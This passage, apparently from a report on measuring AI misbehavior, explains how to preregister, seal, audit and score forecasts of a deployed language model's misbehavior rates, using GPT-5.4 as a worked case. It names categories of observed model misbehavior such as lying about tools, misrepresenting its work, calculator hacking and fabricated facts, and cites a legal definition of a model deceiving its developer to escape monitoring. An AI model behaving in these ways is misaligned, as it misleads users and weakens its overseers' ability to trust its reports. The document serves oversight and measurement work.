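The row for assumptions follows a proposal in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which is about tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a bioweapon. Evaluators can't safely test the dangerous task itself, so they give the model an easier substitute and conclude that a model that fails it would fail the real task too. That conclusion is wrong if the model could do the dangerous task without being able to do the substitute. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish each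 such assumption and its justification, and to have outside experts review both. They propose that development stop if the experts find a justification inadequate.

If a forecast of harassment rests on a weak assumption, a proportionate response would be to widen the range or give no range at all. Stopping development would be far too severe. Stating the assumptions also makes it easier to learn from a wrong forecast. If the specimen forecast turns out badly wrong, the developer can replay Model B's own conversations to find out whether the assumption about users or the one about the software failed.

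Williams and colleagues partly did this by registering the assumptions behind their search for new misbehavior in GPT-5.4, so readers can see how much the result depends on those assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart also observed that a good track record could justify some trust in forecasts, but that no such records existed in 2024. They doubted there would be time to build one, because few generations of models may come before dangerous ones arrive. Forecasts of misbehavior rates are better suited to building a record than forecasts of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, and each release could have tested 20 forecasts.

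### Ways to lock the forecast

The simplest way to prevent later changes to a forecast is to post it in a public registry. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Registries Improve Transparency and Rigor of Research*, an entry on the Open Science Framework (OSF) carries a timestamp and can't be changed. The developer can withdraw the entry, but some basic details remain, so outsiders would still know that it had existed. A public entry shows what the developer predicted and when, but not what the developer already knew at the time.

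A developer may not want to publish its forecast before release, because the entry would reveal an unannounced model. OSF lets researchers keep an entry private for up to four years. During that time, anyone who tries to open it gets a "Page Not Found" error, according to *Leveraging View-Only Links for Private Projects and Embargoed Preregistrations on OSF*, so outsiders may not know it exists. Since June 2015, every new OSF registration has had to become public either immediately or when its embargo ends, according to the Center for Open Science's *Important Update to Registrations on OSF*. A developer that filed five embargoed forecasts and announced only the best one would therefore be found out, but possibly not until four years later, when few people would still care about the model.

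Some registries for research plans, such as AsPredicted, let entries stay private forever. A developer could file any number of forecasts there and publish only the successful ones.

Another way to keep a forecast secret is to publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters that looks random. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, a Cryptopals programming exercise, gives the example of someone who wants to predict the scores of all 2,430 games in a Major League Baseball season without influencing them. They write down their predictions, publish only the hash, and release the document when the season is over. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the published hash.

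The exercise then forges such a prediction by exploiting a weak hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a standard modern function such as SHA-256. But a developer could still accidentally reveal its forecast by hashing a document that contained only a harassment rate between 0.1 and 1,000, to one decimal place. There would be 10,000 possibilities, and anyone could hash them all almost instantly and find the match. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

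The more serious weakness is that a developer can publish many hashes and open only one. *Mathematically provable foresight, a puzzle* describes a man who pretends to have predicted the topic of an exam by hashing every possible topic beforehand and later revealing only the ones that came up. Ten hashes are enough to do this for a misbehavior rate. Suppose a developer publishes hashes of ten forecasts, starting at 5 per 100,000 and each 1.5 times the last, up to 192. For any outcome in that range, one of the forecasts will be within a factor of about 1.2.

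A developer could seal many different forecasts and later open only the most accurate one. Putting all 20 categories in one document makes this much harder, because covering every combination of ten values per category would take 10²⁰ documents. But the developer could still seal one optimistic and one pessimistic document and open whichever did better. To rule that out, outsiders need to know how many hashes there are. A developer could print a single hash in the system card, state that it has sealed no other forecast for that model, and name the date on which it will open the document. If it doesn't open the document on that date, readers should treat the forecast as a miss.

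Unlike a timestamp, an outside custodian, such as an auditor or a government institute, can confirm that it received only one forecast, and it can publish that forecast on the agreed date even if the developer objects. If it also holds a copy of the grader, it can later check that the developer used the same one to count misbehavior. But outsiders have to trust the custodian, and a dishonest developer could give different forecasts to two custodians.

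For an ordinary release, it seems enough for the developer to publish a hash of the forecast before any user gets the model, then put the full forecast in a public registry on release day and print the same hash in the system card. This keeps the model secret until its announcement and shows that the forecast was written before the release.

The registration should include the grader's instructions. OSF accepts files only before researchers submit the original registration, according to its help page *Registration Files*, so a developer that changes a grader would have to file a new registration and link it to the old one. The results and code will need to go elsewhere, because OSF's project file storage will become read-only after February 19, 2027, for lack of funding, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*. Preregistration will continue as before.

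### Amendments, and who may see the outcomes

Developers will sometimes need to change a registration. OSF's help page *Updating Registrations* limits changes to those that reflect unexpected anomalies or events outside the researchers' control, and *Entering Updates (Registrations)* recommends a written justification for each edit. *Update your preregistration*, a guide from the psychology repository PsychArchives, tells researchers who haven't yet had access to the data to file a new version with its own timestamp, while the old one stays on record. Researchers who have had access should leave the plan unchanged and report how they departed from it.

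The rule about access works better for forecasts. A developer may improve its simulation after registering, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, and such an improvement is neither an anomaly nor outside the developer's control. Forbidding it would waste information, so the developer should register the new forecast beside the old one and score both. Readers can then see whether the improvement helped, and the developer gains nothing from revising repeatedly in the hope that one forecast will be right by chance.

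This rule depends on knowing who has seen the outcomes, which is complicated at a company with a live product. Many developers release a new model to a small share of users first. Suppose this early traffic includes 100,000 responses. At GPT-5.4's harassment rate, about 63 would contain harassment, and chance would typically change that count by about 13%. OpenAI's simulated forecast for harassment was off by a factor of 1.7. A forecaster who had seen the early count could therefore easily beat the simulation, provided the early users resembled the rest.

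A developer should register one forecast before the first real user gets the model. It can use early traffic to make a better forecast and register that too, labeled as based on early traffic. The second forecast tests whether the model's behavior with its first users predicts its behavior with later ones, which is a much easier problem than predicting the behavior of an unreleased model.

Some staff have to watch the new model from the first hour to catch harm, so they can't also be the forecasters. Anyone who can still change the forecast, the grader, the data filters or the scoring code should have no access to conversations with the new model, monitoring dashboards or summaries from colleagues. The company's systems can log who opened the data and when, and an auditor can check those logs. Forecasters will still hear news reports and user complaints, so if they revise a forecast after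 release, they should write down what they have heard.

### Who can check the count

Outsiders can check a developer's results against its registration, but they can't check the count itself without the private conversations.

OpenAI tested a partial substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last response. They then graded the responses for misbehavior and compared the rates with those in real use.

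On average, the rates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are better than one might expect from such old data. Sheahan and Carroll report that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and that 3% contained only a greeting. GPT-5.1 nevertheless showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations could not have contained it.

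Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also identified six categories that seemed most connected to agents and tools, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that difference, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 over all the misalignment categories. Even so, the six include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools and misrepresented work, which together made up most of the labels for GPT-5.4, so WildChat is least reliable for the most common kinds of misbehavior.

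Outside researchers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader made only a modest difference on average, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty in the five-model analysis.

Replaying public conversations also can't replace a count of what happened in real use. If a developer published half its true harassment rate, an outsider who replayed WildChat would probably not notice, because a twofold discrepancy is within the method's normal error. The evidence that replaying WildChat works comes from OpenAI's comparison with its own private counts, which outsiders can't check.

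Public conversations may be more useful for comparing developers, who can't share private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. They also didn't have other developers' real misbehavior rates to compare with.

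### Auditors and independent measurement

An auditor with access to the conversations could check the count directly. Once the window closes, the auditor would draw a random sample under the registered rules, run the frozen grader and compare the result with the developer's. The auditor should choose the sample, since the developer could otherwise supply conversations it already knew contained no misbehavior. The auditor should also read some of the flagged and unflagged responses, and check the logs to see whether anyone looked at the outcomes early.

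The recount doesn't always have to cover every conversation. With a sample of 100,000 responses, an auditor could confirm a harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 to within about 25%, which is enough to detect that a developer had reported half the true figure. For self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000, the same sample would contain only about four cases, so the auditor would need most or all of the 700,000 conversations.

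Privacy and trade secrets make developers reluctant to give outsiders this kind of access, but Illinois has written rules for a similar problem. Its new law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must get whatever materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These terms would suit an audit of a forecast, but the law only requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has complied with it, not to count instances of misbehavior again.

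Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects many financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and many safety researchers to lack auditing experience or independence from developers. Recounting labels with a fixed grader is easier than judging whether a company manages catastrophic risk well, so it might be a good first task for new auditors.

Independent groups could also measure outcomes without the developer's data. One could repeat what WildChat did by offering free access to a current model in return for users' permission to publish their chats. This would record how people respond to the new model, which a replay of old chats can't do. The volunteers would differ from ordinary users, though, and would probably avoid sensitive subjects. A model reached through a developer's programming interface may also have a different system prompt from the one in its consumer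 app. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers compare open datasets of this kind with their private data, so that outsiders would know how far to trust the open ones. They see the greatest need for datasets of long conversations in which models use tools.

### What laws and voluntary commitments require

As of December 2026, none of the three main US state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to forecast how often its model will misbehave. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

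| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
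| Numerical misbehavior forecast | No | No | No |

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the California bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard.

The incidents that developers must report are far more serious than the behavior usually included in a misbehavior rate. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A critical safety incident is harm from such a risk, injury or death caused by loss of control or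 theft of the model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Incident reports wouldn't help much in checking a forecast even if the definition were broader. California exempts them from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, but it will anonymize and combine the incidents. Readers won't be able to tell which model was involved or how many responses it had written, so they can't calculate a rate.

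California also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report can be part of the system card and doesn't have to include numerical forecasts. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest forecast that turned out wrong should therefore be legal under this rule. A deliberately false forecast of harassment would probably fall outside the ban, because harassment isn't a catastrophic risk.

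The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale risks, but the estimates can be qualitative. They also agree to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk, which is a forecast of future capabilities rather than of how often a released model will misbehave.

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The review is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige any developer to make a forecast. The audits that Illinois requires won't begin until 2028, but a developer could hire an auditor sooner to keep its forecast on file and recount how often the model misbehaved after release.

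A developer could also make forecasting legally binding on itself by promising, in its published safety framework, to register and score its forecasts. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and Illinois will do the same from 2028, when its auditors will start checking compliance. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so this would work best for behavior such as disabling a monitor, and less well for harassment. Developers have a reason not to make the promise, since breaking it could cost them up to $1 million in California and there is no penalty for leaving it out.

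## Scoring the forecast

When the measurement window closes, the developer has a forecast and a count for every category and needs a rule that turns each pair into a score. Some rules that look reasonable give the best scores to forecasters who misstate what they believe, and others give almost no weight to the most serious categories.

### Rules under which honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model will lie about its tools more often than the last one did. A simple rule would score them by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If they say 70%, they can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If they say 100%, they can expect 0.7, so the rule rewards them for claiming a certainty they don't have. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a version of this rule, the linear score,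 as intuitively appealing but flawed.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating anything else gives them a worse expected score. This assumes forecasters care only about the score, which may not be true when the forecast also affects whether their company can release a model.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a strictly proper rule, the binomial negative log-likelihood (NLL). If the graders label *K* of *N* responses as misbehavior and the forecast rate was *p*, the loss per response is:

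NLL = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The logarithmic score adds −ln *p* for each response that misbehaves and −ln(1 − *p*) for each harmless one, where *p* is the forecast probability that a response misbehaves. The first penalty is large when *p* is tiny, and the second is close to zero unless *p* is high. A lower total means a better forecast.

The proof that this rule is proper takes only a few lines. Let θ be the share of responses that the forecaster expects to be misbehavior. The expected loss from forecasting *p* is then:

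*L*(*p*) = −θ ln *p* − (1 − θ) ln(1 − *p*)

Its slope is:

*L*′(*p*) = −θ/*p* + (1 − θ)/(1 − *p*) = (*p* − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when *p* is below θ and positive when *p* is above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at *p* = θ. Because the loss is linear in *K*, forecasters who are unsure of the rate should use the probability-weighted average of the rates they consider possible.

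### Forecasts of zero

NLL can't score a forecast of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by adding half a case and half a non-case to the counts. In Bayesian terms, this gives the expected rate after updating a standard, nearly uninformative prior, the Beta(½, ½) distribution, on the data. Smoothing raises a forecast based on 100 cases by about half a percent, so it matters mainly for rare categories. Suppose a developer finds no extremism in 200,000 responses and so forecasts 0.25 cases per 100,000. If the real rate were 4.6 per 100,000, as it was for extremism, the loss would exceed that of a perfect forecast by about 9 per 100,000 responses.

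Laplace smoothing adds one case and one non-case to the observed counts. The forecast would then be 0.5 and the extra loss about 6, a third lower. The registration therefore has to state which method the developer uses.

Capping the loss is a worse solution. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a US flu forecasting contest in which the organizers cut off the logarithmic score at −10, so the score was no longer proper. Once a forecaster's probability for an unlikely outcome is low enough to reach the cap, lowering it to zero carries no further penalty, and they can move the leftover probability to outcomes where it might improve their score.

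### One category worked through

Calculator hacking was the simulation's worst miss for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, the previous model's rate was 11.0, and the outcome was 35.2. The losses per 100,000 responses are:

| | Forecast of 1.7 | Previous rate of 11.0 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 35.2 misbehaving responses | 386.6 | 320.8 |
| From the harmless responses | 1.7 | 11.0 |
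| Total | 388.3 | 331.8 |

The simulation's loss is higher by about 56 per 100,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ per response. Williams and colleagues give 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, because they calculated it from unrounded rates.

Over all 700,000 responses, the gap adds up to about 400. Gneiting and Raftery note that a difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities that two forecasts gave to the data, so the observed labels were e⁴⁰⁰ times as probable under a rate of 11.0 as under 1.7. This ratio is absurdly large, given that the baseline of 11.0 was itself off by a factor of 3.2. It is so large because the formula assumes that each forecast puts all its probability on a single rate. The sign of the difference and its size relative to other categories are still informative, but converting it into odds would overstate the evidence.

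### Two side effects of NLL

For rare misbehavior, the harmless responses contribute a loss of almost exactly *p*, so the total is close to *p* − θ ln *p*, where θ is now the observed rate. A perfect forecast would have a loss of θ − θ ln θ. Subtracting the second from the first, and writing *r* for the forecast divided by the outcome, gives the cost of being wrong:

Cost = θ × (*r* − 1 − ln *r*)

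The θ in front means that an error of a given factor costs more in a common category than in a rare one. Williams and colleagues publish the comparison with the previous-rate baseline for all 20 categories, and these five show the range:

| Category | Outcome | Forecast | Previous rate | Simulation's loss minus baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
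| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | −0.4 |

Fabricated facts affected the total 73 times as much as extremism did, and about 230 times as much as sexual content involving minors. If the simulation had underestimated that last category by a factor of 10, the error would have been about 17 per 100,000 responses, a sixth of the error from its actual underestimate of fabricated facts, which was by a factor of 2.5. A developer can therefore get a good average while badly misjudging the categories that people worry about most.

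Epidemiologists have debated a similar problem with COVID-19 forecasts, where large countries dominate the average error. Bracher and colleagues have defended this because that is where the most people fall ill. Their argument doesn't carry over well to misbehavior, because the most common kinds are not the most harmful.

The bracket in the formula treats overestimates and underestimates differently. If the forecast is 10 times too high, *r* is 10 and the bracket is 10 − 1 − 2.30, or 6.7. If it is 10 times too low, *r* is 0.1 and the bracket is 0.1 − 1 + 2.30, or 1.4. As multiples of the true rate, the costs are:

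| Size of error | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 94.4 | 3.6 |

The larger penalty for overestimates in the table is not a reason to forecast low, because the table holds the true rate fixed, whereas the forecaster has to choose a number without knowing the rate. Suppose they forecast 100 and the truth is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. If it is 10, the penalty for overestimating is 6.7 × 10, or 67. If it is 1,000, the penalty for underestimating is 1.4 × 1,000, or 1,400. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the average of the two possible rates, 505.

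The asymmetry can still mislead people who compare forecasts afterwards. If a model's true rate was 50, a developer that forecast 5 scores much better than one that forecast 500, even though the low forecast would have given a false sense of safety.

### Errors as ratios

Few readers can interpret a loss of 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, but an error by a factor of 21 is easy to understand. Williams and colleagues therefore use multiplicative error for most of their descriptions, dividing the larger of the forecast and the outcome by the smaller. A forecast of twice the outcome gets the same error as a forecast of half the outcome, and rare categories count as much as common ones.

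Scoring by multiplicative error rewards a different summary of the forecaster's beliefs than negative log-likelihood does. If a team sees an 80% chance that the rate will be 10 and a 20% chance that a bug in the tools will push it to 100, its best forecast under negative log-likelihood is the mean, 28. If the developer averages the logarithms of the multiplicative errors, the best forecast is the median, 10, and the team can ignore the bug. If the developer averages the errors themselves, the best forecast is about 16. The mean is the most useful of these for planning for harm, because multiplying it by the number of responses gives the expected number of cases.

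In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows that a score mismatched to the question can favor bad forecasters. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who knew the process that generated it with an "optimist" who always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" who always forecast 0.05. When he divided each error by the outcome, the pessimist's average error was about 18 times smaller than the statistician's. When he divided by the forecast instead, the optimist scored best. Both measures are popular because they have no units and read as percentages, according to *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022). Dividing by the outcome would be especially harmful for misbehavior forecasts, because it caps the error at 100% when a forecast is too low but sets no limit when it is too high.

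Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how they will be scored or which summary of their probability distribution to report. Anyone who registers a forecast of "45 per 100,000" should therefore state whether 45 is a mean or a median.

He also describes a family of scores for which the best forecast is the mean, and NLL belongs to it for rare events. Another member, QLIKE, has the same bracket as NLL but with the ratio turned upside down and no θ in front. The penalty is 6.7 for an underestimate by a factor of 10 and 1.4 for an overestimate by the same factor, however common the category is. These penalties are closer to what a safety team cares about. But QLIKE breaks down when the count is zero, and zero counts are most likely in the rare, grave categories where QLIKE would be most useful.

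### Weighting by severity

A developer can make serious categories count for more by multiplying each category's NLL by a weight. If the developer fixes the weights in advance, the total remains proper, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which forecast minimizes it, and a sum of proper scores is proper.

The weights have to offset differences in how common the categories are, as well as reflect severity. One way is to divide each category's severity rating by its previous rate. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that a score stays proper when it is scaled by past observations, but generally not when it is scaled by the later outcome. With equal severity ratings, GPT-5.4's extremism result would then count about four times as much as its fabricated-facts result, instead of 1/73 as much.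 However, extremism's previous rate came from only about two cases, and one more would have cut its weight by almost a third. An average over several earlier models would be steadier.

The ratings are value judgments. If a developer publishes them along with the score for each category, readers who disagree with them can apply their own.

Weighting scores by what happened causes a subtler problem, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call the forecaster's dilemma. If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, as they tend to, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Their simulation compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every ideal forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times the ideal forecaster's over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35).

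Sorting categories by their outcomes can mislead in the same way. Williams and colleagues report that the simulation beat the previous-rate baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern comes from the sorting, because the baseline predicts no change. It must therefore be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group and by a smaller factor in every category of the second.

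Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping by the forecast rather than by the outcome. He gives the example of groceries that sold no units on a given day. Any sensible forecast for them was above zero, so as a group they will always look overpredicted, even if the forecasts were ideal. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the baseline in four of the eight categories where it predicted a change of at least 1.5, and in seven of the other twelve. This grouping gives no sign that the simulation does better when it predicts a large change. Grouping by the forecast is also more useful for a release decision, because the developer knows only the predicted change at that point.

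### Scoring ranges and whole distributions

A range needs a score that considers both its width and whether it contained the outcome. Counting successes isn't enough, because a range from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000 can never fail. For a central range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, Gneiting and Raftery propose the *interval score*, written here as a penalty:

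Interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from *y* to the range, if *y* is outside it)

For example, the specimen registration for Model B gave harassment an 80% range of 25 to 130. α is therefore 0.2, and each unit outside the range adds 10 to the score. Any outcome inside the range scores 105, the width of the range. An outcome of 150 is 20 above the range, so it scores 105 + 10 × 20, or 305.

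Gneiting and Raftery tested three ways of making 95% ranges for a series whose uncertainty kept changing. The ranges from all three methods contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One method had the narrowest ranges on average, partly because it shrank the range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Its interval score was worse than the standard method's (10.64 against 9.55), which revealed a flaw that wasn't visible in its coverage or average width.

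On the ordinary scale, common categories dominate this score too. A developer can avoid that by taking the logarithms of the outcome and both ends of the range before scoring. The specimen range then has a width of ln(130/25), or 1.65, and an outcome of 150 adds a penalty of 10 × ln(150/130), or 1.43. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting such scores beside the ordinary ones. When they rescored COVID-19 forecasts this way, the ranking of the models changed considerably, although the combined forecast still ranked first. They warn that taking logarithms of the finished scores instead of the data makes the score improper and favors overconfident forecasts. They also point out that zero has no logarithm, so a developer has to add a small constant to every value and should choose that constant in advance.

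Some forecasters can give a probability for every possible rate. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares this whole distribution with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the rate will be *x* or lower, and **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the observed rate *y* is *x* or lower and 0 otherwise. The CRPS squares the gap between them at every possible rate and adds up the results. Suppose a developer thinks 30, 60 and 90 are equally likely, and the outcome is 60. Between 30 and 60 the forecast probability is ⅓ when it should be 0, and between 60 and 90 it is ⅔ when it should be 1. Each gap contributes 30 × (⅓)², for a total of 6.7. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the distance from the outcome, so a developer can compare the two kinds of forecast directly. Averaging the interval scores for several ranges,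 with suitable weights, gives nearly the same result and only requires the developer to register a median and a few ranges.

The logarithmic score also works for distributions, but it can disagree with the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets the better logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to 190, but the second gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and recommends always including the logarithmic one. Bracher and colleagues are more sympathetic to scores that give credit for being close. Closeness seems important for misbehavior rates, since a developer that expected 80 cases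 would be better prepared for 190 than one that expected 60.

### Skill against a baseline

A loss means little without something to compare it with. Weather forecasters often use a *skill score*, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse:

Skill = 1 − (forecast's excess loss / baseline's excess loss)

Excess loss is the loss beyond that of a perfect forecast. The simulation's skill was 0.998 for lying about tools and −3.4 for calculator hacking.

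A skill score can be very negative even when the forecast's error is small, if the baseline happens to be almost right. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in 259.1 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation had forecast 281.2, an error of 8.5%, but the baseline, which was the previous rate, was 256.0, so the simulation's skill was about −47. If skill were averaged over categories, this small error would dominate the average. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper, though Bosse and colleagues think this is mostly not a problem in practice.

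Williams and colleagues subtracted the baseline's loss from the forecast's, which avoids both problems. The baseline's loss doesn't depend on the forecast, so subtracting it can't change which forecast is best.

### Why 20 categories are not 20 tests

Williams and colleagues registered a *sign-flip test* to decide whether an average difference could be due to chance. If two methods are equally good, each category's difference could as easily have favored the other method. The test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs for these differences, about a million for 20 categories, and calculates the share of combinations whose average favors the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

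The test treats the categories as independent, but they share the same replay software, users and grader model. Williams and colleagues suspect that their simulation has a fixed bias, which shows up mostly in categories whose real rates barely changed. If a software flaw pushes 15 forecasts down together, the test counts that single error as 15 independent ones.

A standard formula shows how much correlation between errors matters. If the errors in any two of *n* categories have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent errors. With 20 categories and a correlation of 0.3, the average is about as informative as that of three independent errors. Nobody has published the real correlation, and the problem has no easy solution. Bracher and colleagues note that the test forecasters most often use to compare methods has no widely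 accepted extension for forecasts of several related series.

The same problem makes one release weak evidence about *calibration*. A developer's 80% ranges are calibrated if they contain the outcome 80% of the time in the long run. In one release, whether all 20 ranges succeed or only 8 do might depend on whether something went wrong with the software, so neither result would show what to expect next time. With 100 independent ranges, the observed share would usually fall within 8 percentage points of the true one. If each release provides the equivalent of three independent ranges, collecting 100 takes about 33 releases. At the pace of the four GPT-5 models, that would take roughly five years, and the developer will probably have replaced its simulation several times by then. A developer should still keep a running tally, because serious overconfidence would show up much sooner.

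Calibration alone is also a weak standard, because a developer could be well calibrated by giving every category the same wide range based on past changes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as precise as possible while keeping them calibrated, and the interval score measures both.

### Scores to report together

No single score covers all of this, but a long list would let a developer emphasize whichever looked best. Four seem enough:

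1. The average NLL difference from the previous-rate baseline, which the registration should name as the main test. It is proper, it suits counts of labels, and it works even when a count is zero.
2. The multiplicative error for every category, marked as too high or too low, with the median and the worst case. Readers can understand it immediately, and one enormous error can't hide behind a good average. A mean would be less useful, since a single error of 21× raises the mean of 20 categories by about 1.
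3. The NLL difference with severity weights from the registration. If it disagrees with the unweighted result, the developer is forecasting common misbehavior better than grave misbehavior, or the reverse.
4. For ranges, the interval score on the logarithmic scale and the share of outcomes that fell inside, both for this release and for all releases so far.

The developer should also publish the forecast, the number of labeled responses and the sample size for each category, so that anyone who prefers another scoring rule can apply it.

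## The GPT-5.4 forecast and its results

OpenAI's researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, and the main one failed. Simulating the model's deployment predicted its misbehavior no better than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation did better against a forecast based on hard-prompt tests and was good at predicting which kinds of misbehavior would become more common, but both results are weaker than they appear.

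### From registration to results

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 5 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Thinking, with estimates for 11 kinds of disallowed content in the system card |
| March 6 | The researchers register forecasts for 20 categories |
| March 12 to 26 | Measurement window |
| April 20 | The researchers register new forecasts from an improved simulation |
| April 21 | They look at the outcomes for the first time |
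| June 16 | OpenAI publishes the results |

OpenAI had already begun rolling out GPT-5.4 when Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, though they describe the registration as coming before the release. OpenAI's launch announcement said the model was available to paying ChatGPT users "starting today", and Fortune (2026) reported on March 5 that the rollout was happening that day. Some people got the model after the registration, because the rollout was gradual and business and education customers had to switch the model on themselves, so at best the researchers registered these forecasts during the release.

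In April the researchers changed only the predicted rates, leaving the categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests the same. They report that they first looked at the outcomes a day later, so the April forecasts were outcome-blinded, but these forecasts were made more than six weeks after the model's release.

A good score for the April forecasts would show that the method works well after weeks of extra engineering. Only the March forecasts and the system card can show how well OpenAI could predict GPT-5.4's behavior around the time it released the model.

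After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered figures. One was the miscopied rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, described earlier. The other was in how they calculated the forecasts based on hard prompts. Both mistakes had made the alternatives to the simulation look worse than they were.

### The three hypotheses

1. **Main hypothesis.** Over all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts are more accurate than the previous-rate baseline.
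2. **Second hypothesis.** Over the nine categories that have a hard-prompt test, the simulation's forecasts are more accurate than forecasts calculated from those tests.
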